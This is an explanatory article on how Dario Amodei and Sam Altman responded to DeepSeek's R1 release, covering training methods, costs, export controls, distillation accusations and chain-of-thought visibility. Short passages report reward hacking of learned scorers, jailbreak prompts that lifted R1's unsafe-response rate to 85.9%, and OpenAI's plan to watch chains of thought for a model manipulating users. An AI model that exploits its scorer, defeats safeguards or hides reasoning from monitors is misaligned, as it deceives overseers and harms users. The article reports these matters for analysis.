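# How US AI lab leaders responded to DeepSeek's openness in 2025

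## What DeepSeek published in January 2025 and what it kept back

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that the hedge fund High-Flyer founded in 2023 and owns. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives an answer. The best public reasoning model until then was o1, which the American company OpenAI had presented in September 2024. R1 came close to o1 on tests of mathematics, science and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1 and published a paper on how it had trained the model. Within weeks Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American laboratory Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, had responded publicly.

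Financial markets responded sooner. By 26 January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded on Apple's App Store, and the next day shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17% (Ball, *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't*, Lawfare, 2025). The Nasdaq index lost more than 3% the same day (Brookings, *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips*, 2025). News coverage noted that using R1 cost about a twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1, and that DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million to train DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model of December 2024 on which it built R1.

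### Three kinds of openness

R1 was not strictly "open source", although many commentators called it that. The term means a release with everything an outsider needs to study and rebuild the system. A laboratory can be open in three separate ways. It can release a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, so that anyone who has them can run and modify the model. Such a model is called "open-weight". It can disclose its methods, meaning the algorithm, data, computing power, cost and failed attempts. It can also show the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards its answer.

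Releasing a model's weights, publishing its training recipe and showing its chain of thought are largely separate choices. A file of weights contains no record of the data and training runs behind it, so a company can release a finished model and keep the recipe secret. It can also publish the recipe and sell the model only as an online service, where it decides whether users see the chain of thought or just the answer. But anyone who runs a downloaded reasoning model on their own machines can see everything it generates, so a company that releases the weights can no longer hide the chain of thought.

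### Weights and architecture

DeepSeek released the weights of R1, of a related experimental model called R1-Zero, and of six smaller models. It released R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. The terms allowed commercial use and the training of new models on R1's outputs, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month earlier, describes the architecture. V3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts. In each of these layers, one expert processes every token (a word or piece of a word), and the network picks eight more from 256 others. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, which keeps computing costs down.

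*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that Google's GShard system of 2020 and the Mixtral model of January 2024 used a mixture-of-experts design before DeepSeek did, and concludes that V3's architecture, at least, had precedents. The V3 report is more notable for its engineering detail. DeepSeek explained how it reduced the memory needed to generate text, used low-precision 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, and kept chips calculating while they exchanged data. It also listed the learning rates and batch sizes.

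*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the January paper, includes a table comparing R1 and V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1. DeepSeek could fill in the rows for architecture and number of weights only for its own two models, and the American models have dashes there, which suggests how uncommon publishing such details was.

### The training method

DeepSeek described R1's training twice, in the January paper and in a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues, which *Nature* published on 17 September 2025. Both begin with R1-Zero, an experiment to see how far reinforcement learning alone could improve a model. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts and the training strengthens the behaviour that scores better. Developers normally start by having the model imitate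 worked examples. DeepSeek skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, using an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

1. The model receives a question, with an instruction to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. It writes a group of responses, 16 in the settings that DeepSeek published in September.
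2. Fixed rules score each response. For a mathematics problem, a program checks the final answer against the known one; for a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases. A further reward goes to responses that use the tags correctly.
3. The algorithm turns each score into an "advantage": the score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. A cap limits how much any single response can contribute to an update, and a penalty holds the model near a reference copy of itself.

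If 4 of the 16 responses are right, each worth 1 point, and all 16 use the tags properly, the average accuracy score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right response then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. PPO, an older and widely used algorithm, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how well a response should score. GRPO uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

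DeepSeek deliberately kept the scoring rules crude because it had found that when a neural network does the scoring in a long training run, the model being trained may learn to exploit the scorer's flaws, a failure known as reward hacking. As a result, the method suits only problems with checkable answers. Guo and colleagues concede that tasks such as writing remain an open challenge for it.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Its accuracy on a single try rose from 15.6% before training to 71.0% afterward (77.9% in the *Nature* version of the paper). When DeepSeek took the most common answer among 64 tries, accuracy reached 86.7%. An early version of o1 scored 74.4% on a single try. As training went on, R1-Zero's responses grew longer, and it began to recheck its steps and try other approaches,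 although nobody had given it examples of that.

It is unclear how much of this came from reinforcement learning alone, because the base model had already been trained on a lot of worked mathematics. DeepSeek acknowledged this in a later revision of *DeepSeek-R1* and reported a control experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small open-weight model that predates o1 and so could not have learned from o1-style reasoning. The instruction-tuned version of that model scored 7.9% on the same examination, and the version DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning scored 22.3%. The gain from reinforcement learning therefore does not depend on leaked reasoning from o1, though it is much smaller in a model of that size.

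R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For R1 itself DeepSeek therefore used a longer sequence:

- fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples of reasoning;
- reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for sticking to one language;
- fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, some 600,000 of them reasoning problems for which DeepSeek had kept only the correct responses;
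- a last round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness as well as reasoning.

The result scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1.

DeepSeek also used the same 800,000 samples for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It compared this method with reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-weight model from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. The model scored 47.0% on the AIME when trained with reinforcement learning and 72.6% when trained on R1's samples instead, which was also far less expensive. This result gives a laboratory a strong commercial reason to hide its models' chains of thought, since a rival who collects enough of them can skip the hard part of developing a reasoning model.

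DeepSeek also reported two methods that had not worked. The first was rewarding individual steps of reasoning as well as final answers. Steps are hard to define, judging them automatically is unreliable, and using a trained model to judge them can lead to reward hacking. The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations, as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo did when playing Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. The company added that others might still succeed with either method. Even so, such a list can save a competitor months of work, and companies seldom publish one.

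### Where the $5.6 million comes from

The V3 report calculates its cost figure by multiplying GPU-hours by an hourly price. A GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The chip is Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the United States restricted chip exports in 2022.

| Stage of training V3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
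| Extending the length of text V3 can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is a rental price that DeepSeek said it had assumed. The company ran the training on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, and the total excludes the cost of buying them. DeepSeek said the total also excludes earlier research and trial runs to test architectures, algorithms and data. Ball called the figure a marginal cost, which is fair because it is what one more run would cost a company that already had the chips, staff and knowledge.

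The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for V3's post-training also leave out the training of an internal version of R1, which generated reasoning data used in that post-training. Training such a model would take far more than that, since R1-Zero alone took 101,000 GPU-hours.

The figure is therefore believable as the cost of one training run, but it is a poor guide to DeepSeek's total spending. Amodei relied heavily on this distinction in his response. The figure also excludes R1, and the January paper gave no cost for that model.

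### What DeepSeek withheld, and what it added in September

DeepSeek did not release its training data. The V3 report describes 14.8 trillion "high-quality and diverse tokens", with more mathematics, code and languages than its predecessor's data, but it does not list the sources. DeepSeek also did not publish the full training code. Its own list of releases consists of weights and the code for running the models. It disclosed no total for research, staff or hardware, which left room for speculation. Brookings mentioned a suggestion, unsubstantiated at the time, that the company had more computing power than it admitted. An outsider in January 2025 could run R1, alter it and try its training method on another model, but could not rebuild V3 from the published material.

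The September version closed some of these gaps. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* highlighted the cost of training R1, $294,000 on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. This figure is calculated as before, from 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, and has the same limits, since it excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model with other chips. Guo and colleagues also published detailed training settings and described the models that had scored helpfulness and safety. The later revision breaks down the reinforcement-learning questions by type, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 in programming. DeepSeek provided samples of the data itself.

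Two of the additions were awkward for DeepSeek. The company disclosed that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which was sensitive because OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately included such text in the final phase of pre-training. The other addition was a safety evaluation in which R1 rated as moderately safe, about level with GPT-4o. But when testers used "jailbreak" prompts, which are designed to defeat a model's safeguards, the share of unsafe responses rose from 25.2% to 85.9%. An external filter cut that to 4.3%, but people who download the weights would have to build their own filter.

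*Nature* also published the referees' reports. One referee, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, told Science News (*A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*) that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review. However, he thought it premature to draw conclusions about what goes on inside the models.

### What American laboratories published

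OpenAI had done none of this for o1. It kept the weights private, showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text, and, as Ball noted, did not document the training method in any technical detail. The o1 announcement did reveal that longer chains of thought produced better answers, and the R1 paper credits OpenAI with introducing that approach. Ball thought the underlying method was fairly simple and that a capable team that knew it worked would probably find it. If he was right, OpenAI's secrecy gave it a lead of about four months.

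Ball wrote that America's frontier labs, OpenAI among them, had largely stopped publishing weights together with a detailed technical paper, with Meta the notable exception. By his account, Meta's openness met derision in Washington as often as applause. A bill that would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of frontier open-weight models came close to passing in 2024 as part of the annual defence act. Its supporters worried about misuse, because anyone who has a model's weights can strip out its safeguards. Ball accepted that this risk might grow as models became more capable, but he thought that neither o1 nor R1 was yet capable enough to be truly dangerous, and that for the time being the benefits of open weights outweighed the risk.

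## Amodei's response: costs and chips matter more than open weights

Amodei responded on 29 January 2025, nine days after R1's release, with the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. It mainly argued that US export controls on advanced AI chips now mattered more than ever, although some commentators took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls did not work. To make that case, he first explained why a good, cheap Chinese model was roughly what people in the industry should have expected.

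### Why cheaper training does not mean fewer chips

Amodei began with scaling laws, the finding that models improve steadily as companies spend more on training them. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%.

The cost of reaching any given level also keeps falling because engineers find better designs and chips improve. An idea that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the 40% model from $10 million to $5 million. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms increased efficiency by about 1.68x a year. By 2025 he guessed that the total gain, including hardware, was about 4x a year. He argued that companies spend the savings on training smarter models because those models are so valuable. He therefore found the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling".

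A new kind of training, reinforcement learning on chains of thought, appeared in 2024. Laboratories had spent so little on it that increasing spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies with strong base models could temporarily turn them into good reasoning models. Amodei called this a "crossover point" and predicted that it would end quickly, once companies were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on this training.

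By this reasoning, V3 was the more notable model. Amodei praised its engineers for "genuine and impressive innovations", especially in handling the key-value cache (the working memory a model keeps while it generates text) and in pushing the mixture-of-experts design further than before. He found R1 much less interesting because it essentially replicated o1, and he thought that producing it from V3 had probably been very cheap. DeepSeek's later figures supported his view of the cost, showing that R1 took about a twentieth of the GPU-hours that V3 did.

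Amodei did not mention R1-Zero, which is a large omission because it was the best public evidence of how much reinforcement learning could achieve without worked examples. He did write that Anthropic and many other companies had already found that such training greatly improves performance in mathematics and coding, so those companies may have learned little from R1-Zero. Everyone else learned a training method from it.

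### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei's main calculation compares V3 with American models about a year older. If training costs fall about 4x a year, a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train. Amodei estimated that V3 was worse by about 2x on the scaling curve, meaning that a model of its quality would have cost half as much even at the older models' training costs. Multiplying 4x by 2x gives 8x, so V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much to train as the older American models.

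Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for the training run. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train but declined to be more precise, so the amounts in the left column below are illustrative.

| Assumed training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Multiple of V3's $5.576 million |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 3.6 |
| $30 million | 5.4 |
| $40 million | 7.2 |
| $50 million | 9.0 |

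DeepSeek-V3 beats the expected eightfold drop in training cost only if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost more than about $45 million to train. Amodei concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The second half of that verdict is less well supported than the first. Amodei also wrote that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and if costs fall 4x a year, they fall by a factor of only 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. With his factor of 2 for quality, the expected saving becomes 4.5x to 6.3x. V3 was therefore behind the trend if Sonnet cost $20 million, on it at $30 million and ahead of it at $40 million. All three figures fit "a few $10M's". The factor of 2 was also his own estimate, and he cited no benchmark for it. His numbers do show that V3 was somewhere near the trend, which is enough to refute the popular story that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost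 American companies billions.

That story also compared one training run with whole companies' budgets. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that this was a third to a half of what a major American lab had. DeepSeek had not confirmed the number of chips.

*Anthropic CEO* (2025), a commentary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, accepted much of this but raised two objections. The first was that the Sonnet that beat V3 at coding was a newer version than the one whose age Amodei cited. If so, he combined the age of one model with the performance of another and overstated DeepSeek's lag. Amodei's essay does not specify a version, so the objection stands. The second was that Anthropic had an interest in playing down R1 because it did not yet sell a reasoning model. Anthropic did have that interest, but DeepSeek's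 own GPU-hour figures support Amodei's view that most of the expense was in V3.

### The case for export controls

Amodei expected that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He expected American companies to have the chips. He feared that if China had them too, it could put more of its talent and money into military uses and take a commanding lead. If China lacked them, he thought the United States and its allies would be ahead for a time, and might stay ahead because AI systems can help build better ones. He considered well-enforced export controls the only thing that could keep China from getting millions of chips.

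Amodei did not think DeepSeek's chips showed that the export controls had failed. He argued that the controls were not designed to stop a company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that a company can hide $1 billion of purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion.

Brookings argued on the same day that the controls might be speeding China up, because scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to use computing power efficiently. Amodei had anticipated this argument, writing that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals and that the controls were not the main reason it innovated. The evidence favours Brookings on one point. Nvidia had slowed the links between chips in the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and some of DeepSeek's cleverest engineering kept those chips busy while they exchanged data. But efficient methods make any number of chips go further,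 so a DeepSeek with the same methods and ten times the chips would presumably have trained a better model. Brookings identified a side effect of the controls but did not show that China gained from them overall.

Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translated a Chinese engineer's rebuttal to Amodei's essay. The engineer agreed with Amodei that V3 was a predictable step and that DeepSeek's strength lay in engineering, but thought AI would spread as energy technology and cloud computing had, through published papers, shared code and common engineering practice. Export controls, in the engineer's view, could change only the pace. Amodei largely granted this. In an interview a week after the essay, he said that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years and that the biggest American lead he could imagine was about two years. He still wanted that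 lead, partly so that American companies could use some of that time to make their systems safe. The two differ mainly on whether a temporary lead is worth having, which the rebuttal does not address.

### What he said about openness

The essay never discusses open weights. What it has on transparency is in three footnotes:

- Footnote 1 takes DeepSeek "at their word" that it trained the model as its paper described, and takes no position on reports that it had distilled Western models.
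- Footnote 5 accepts the $6 million but points out that outsiders can verify the size of the model and cannot verify the number of tokens.
- Footnote 8 suggests that R1 drew so much attention partly because users could read its chain of thought. Amodei called this "a user interface choice" unrelated to the model itself.

Outsiders could verify V3's size only because DeepSeek had released the weights, so Amodei relied on DeepSeek's openness without discussing it. Footnote 8 treats showing the chain of thought as a design choice, which is true of DeepSeek's app, but anyone who runs the downloaded model can see its chain of thought. Design is also not the only reason to hide it, since Amodei said a week later that some companies do so to hinder distillation.

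In an interview released on 5 February 2025, ChinaTalk podcast host Jordan Schneider asked Amodei what he made of DeepSeek's decision to release its model as open source. Amodei answered that it mattered far more that a Chinese company had produced a strong, efficient model. He said he would have written almost the same essay if DeepSeek had offered the model only through its own servers, and he called the availability of the weights "mostly — not entirely, but mostly — a red herring".

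His reasons were partly commercial. He thought a rival model's strength determined 80 to 90% of how much it mattered to Anthropic as competition, and he had seen no sign that customers preferred open weights for their own sake. Someone has to pay to run any model in a data center, whoever owns the weights. He also thought it was misleading to compare open weights with open-source software, because weights are "just a bunch of numbers" with no source code to read. He added that companies that start by releasing weights often stop when they need to make a profit.

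Amodei thought security risk also depended on how powerful a model was. He was not concerned about China obtaining a weak model, but he did not want it to obtain a very powerful one, whether by stealing it or because someone had released it.

This last answer weakens Amodei's claim that open weights are a "red herring". If releasing a powerful model is as bad as letting someone steal it, then openness matters a great deal for powerful models, which Amodei expected within two years. His dismissal therefore applies much better to R1 than to its successors. It also covered only weights. Neither man discussed whether a company should publish its training methods, although Amodei said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety work.

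Amodei also criticized R1's safeguards. Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did worse than almost any other the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He didn't think models of the time were truly dangerous in this way, but he thought they might be within a year or so. He gave no scores and did not present the result as an argument against open weights.

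### From no position on distillation to a string of accusations

In the interview, Amodei said he had not looked closely at OpenAI's evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. A year later, his own company made a similar accusation against three Chinese laboratories. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories from internet addresses, account data and other traces, and had linked some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers.

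DeepSeek reportedly prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produces chains of thought for training. It also had Claude grade answers, so that Claude could serve as the scorer in reinforcement learning. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

In June, Anthropic also told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, it had accused seven China-based laboratories, including DeepSeek, WDEZ reported. China's commerce ministry said that similar accusations from US officials had no basis in fact or law (Caixin, *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练*, 2026). An industry researcher told the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times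 that distillation was a common technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

Anthropic saw the campaigns as a further argument for export controls. It wrote that Chinese progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that people were therefore wrong to treat this progress as proof that engineers could innovate around the controls. Just Security agreed that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

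How much they depended on distillation is unknown. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither Anthropic's figures nor the US government's measure distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the February total. Its 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples it had used to fine-tune R1. Anthropic did not say that DeepSeek had used Claude to train V3 or R1, so the accusation does not settle the question Amodei left open in footnote 1.

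### The statement of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against Chinese open models, and dozens of technology companies signed a letter defending open weights. Anthropic did not sign it, and critics accused the company of wanting a ban. Amodei replied on 27 July in a statement on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated one. He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good", and that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about his real worries.

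The greater of these was that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful models and use them for military superiority or repression. Whether it released the weights was irrelevant, and the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for the Chinese army. The lesser was that people might use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He asked for three measures:

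- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling;
- action against industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Amodei had already advocated the first of these in his 2025 essay, and he still ranked chips well above openness. His view of distillation had changed most. He now believed that it could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. He had also become more specific about the benefits and risks of open weights. He agreed with the letter that they increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. But he wrote that open models may carry a higher risk of misuse than closed ones, because developers have little ability to monitor them or add guardrails and cannot withdraw them after release. In 2025 he had called the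 security difference between open and closed models "overblown" for some purposes. He still did not discuss whether companies should publish their training methods.

Suspicion of commercial motives persisted. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. Amodei's best answer is that he opposed the ban, the measure that would have helped Anthropic most directly. Mandatory testing could still favour closed models. A company selling access to a closed model can monitor its users and fix faults later, and a regulator may count that in its favour. The developer of an open model would have to show that the model is safe without monitoring or later fixes.

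### The forecast, almost two years later

Amodei predicted in January 2025 that the period in which several companies could make good reasoning models would soon end, but it did not. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days between its release and that of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or better score. R1 was 130 days behind when DeepSeek released it. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind in November 2026. By 3 December, with no stronger open model available, the gap had widened to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

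Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its general index of capabilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for as easily. It also found that the gap had been smallest around the release of R1, so it is uncertain whether open models have come closer to closed ones since then. Laboratories may also have stronger closed models that they have not released.

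Even so, Amodei's forecast is wrong by his own standard. He counted the DeepSeek model that prompted it as a good reasoning model, though it was about four months behind o1. Several companies still make models that trail the best by about as much.

Amodei was right about chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has the capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by March 2026, so China does have chips in the millions by simple count. But the better of the two has about three-quarters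 of the computing power of an H100, and Nvidia's newer chips have two and a half times the power of an H100.

China stayed far behind in computing power, as Amodei expected, but he did not expect its best public models to stay only months behind. He now attributes the models' smaller lag mostly to distillation and has given little attention to another possible explanation, the methods published by DeepSeek and others.

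## Altman's response: an admission about open source, with limits

Sam Altman discussed DeepSeek's openness in a question-and-answer session on Reddit on 31 January 2025, two days after Amodei published his essay. OpenAI held the session to talk about "the future of AI" and o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model it released the same day, as it announced in a forum post, *Reddit AMA with OpenAI's Sam Altman, Mark Chen, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan*. The company had previewed o3-mini in December, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025), so the model was not a reaction to R1. Users also asked about DeepSeek, but Altman and five colleagues left quite a few of those questions unanswered in the hour-long session, as Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They've 'Been on the Wrong Side of History'* noted.

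### The "wrong side of history"

One user asked, "Would you consider releasing some model weights, and publishing some research?" Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it. He wrote, "i personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here", and said the company needed a different open source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared this view and that it was "not our current highest priority". *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Been on "The Wrong Side of History"* (Sherrer, 2025) printed the exchange in full.

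Altman was giving a personal opinion and did not commit OpenAI to anything. Even so, he conceded much more than Amodei, who five days later called the availability of DeepSeek's weights mostly a red herring.

It is less clear what he conceded. The user had asked about weights and research together, so "here" could refer to either or both, and published accounts differ. The news agency AFP, in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), took Altman to mean openness about how the company's technology works, and mentioned only the research part of the question. TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3's reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* also took the remark to be about research. The programmer Willison (2025) introduced the same words on his blog as an answer to a question about releasing model weights.

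Altman's wording slightly favors the reading that he meant model weights. "Open source strategy" normally refers to releasing software or models, and a company can publish papers without having one. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, also seems to have understood the question that way, since he replied about models. But Altman's "yes, we are discussing" answered the whole question. It would be a stretch to quote him as admitting that OpenAI should have published its training methods, the part of DeepSeek's openness that taught other developers the most.

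Weil's reply was also ambiguous. He wrote that OpenAI had "done this in the past with previous models" and was considering doing more of it, but had not made a final decision. Business Today (2025) reported this as suggesting that OpenAI might open up models that were no longer cutting-edge. Weil may have meant that, but his words could equally mean that OpenAI had released weights before, as it did with GPT-2 in 2019, and might do so again with a new model.

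Another user called DeepSeek's model very impressive, said it had probably learned from other models' output, and asked how it changed OpenAI's plans. Altman called it a very good model and predicted that OpenAI would make better ones but "maintain less of a lead than we did in previous years". He did not address the remark about other models' output, although OpenAI had complained about this two days earlier. His forecast has proved more accurate than Amodei's prediction that the "crossover point" would pass quickly.

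### More visible reasoning, but not the raw text

Altman explicitly credited DeepSeek for OpenAI's plan to show more of its models' reasoning. When a user asked whether OpenAI would ever show the reasoning tokens (the raw chain of thought), he promised "a much more helpful and detailed version" soon and added, "credit to r1 for updating us".

On 6 February, OpenAI began showing free and paying users of o3-mini a longer, more detailed account of the model's chain of thought. Until then, users of o1 and o3-mini had seen only a brief summary, and OpenAI had threatened to ban people who tried to trick o1 into revealing the rest. The new account was still not the model's own text. According to an OpenAI representative cited in *OpenAI's o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses* (Jackson, 2025), an extra processing step simplified complicated passages, removed unsafe content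 and translated the result into the user's language. The representative said the raw text stayed hidden because it was hard to understand.

Weil had given a more commercial reason on Reddit, saying that "showing all chain of thought leads to competitive distillation". He acknowledged that at least the most advanced users wanted to see it, and said OpenAI would look for a balance. DeepSeek successfully distilled R1 into smaller models, which shows that he had reason to worry.

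OpenAI had also given a safety reason for hiding o1's chain of thought. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its announcement of o1, the company explained that it might one day want to monitor chains of thought for signs that a model was manipulating its user. That works only if the model writes down what it is really "thinking". If OpenAI trained the chain of thought to be polite or to follow its policies, the model might learn to leave out the things a monitor should catch. So OpenAI wanted to leave the text untrained, but it did not want to show users untrained text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and admitted that the decision had disadvantages.

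This is a serious argument, and R1 illustrates the trade-off. DeepSeek made R1's reasoning pleasant to read partly by rewarding the model during training for sticking to one language, whereas OpenAI translated o3-mini's reasoning afterward. But OpenAI could have left the chain of thought untrained and still shown the raw text to developers who accepted the risk of seeing offensive or misleading passages. Fear of distillation better explains why it did not.

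The longer summaries were useful in practice. TechTalks' reviewer had earlier compared o1 and R1 on messy web data and found o1 slightly better, but preferred R1 for real applications because its mistakes were easier to trace. In one failed test, R1's chain of thought showed that the problem was in the software that fetched the data, while o1 gave a wrong answer and a vague outline of its reasoning. After the February change, the reviewer gave o3-mini a jumbled file of stock prices and asked what a portfolio with $140 invested every month would be worth. This time the reviewer could see which stocks the model had picked out, which it had ignored and how it had divided the money.

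OpenAI had also become more competitive on price. TechTalks listed o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1. American providers charged about $7 to $8 for R1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19.

OpenAI has moved little further since. It states in *Reasoning models*, a developer guide that uses GPT-5.5 as its main example, that it does not expose raw reasoning tokens. Developers can request a summary, though for the latest models they may first have to verify their organization. They pay for the hidden tokens, which can number in the tens of thousands for a hard problem. To have a model continue from its earlier reasoning, they can send that reasoning back in an encrypted form that they cannot read. OpenAI's guide to its newer models, *Using GPT-6*, refers developers to *Reasoning models*. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complains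 that the company's coding tool shows only the headings of its summaries.

### The accusation of distillation

While Altman was praising R1, OpenAI was accusing DeepSeek of copying from it. On 29 January OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation, which its terms of service forbid when the aim is to build a competing model. OpenAI was more cautious in its statement for Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025), saying it was reviewing "indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models" and would share information as it learned more. Amodei took no position on the accusation in his essay of the same day.

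The public learned very little about the evidence. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" but did not describe it, and Semafor quoted him as saying only that theft was "possible". *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI declined to give details when asked. OpenAI said it had worked with Microsoft to identify distillation attempts and had closed the accounts responsible, but did not say whether any belonged to DeepSeek. Nolan pointed out that OpenAI would find it hard to prove what DeepSeek had done without access to DeepSeek's internal data.

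Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer and a member of the Reddit panel, said the same month that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The accusation could still be true, because a company can develop its own training method and also train on a rival's outputs. But Chen's comment rules out the simplest explanation, that DeepSeek got R1 by copying o1. OpenAI had hidden o1's raw chains of thought, so DeepSeek could have collected only the model's answers and summaries. Nolan thought these might have been enough to help train a rival, but DeepSeek could not have learned the reinforcement learning method it used for R1-Zero from them.

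In September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that V3's training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 did learn from OpenAI's output to some extent. The disclosure does not show that DeepSeek queried OpenAI's models to collect training data, which is the more serious charge. Anthropic's later accusation about Claude makes that charge more plausible but does not prove it.

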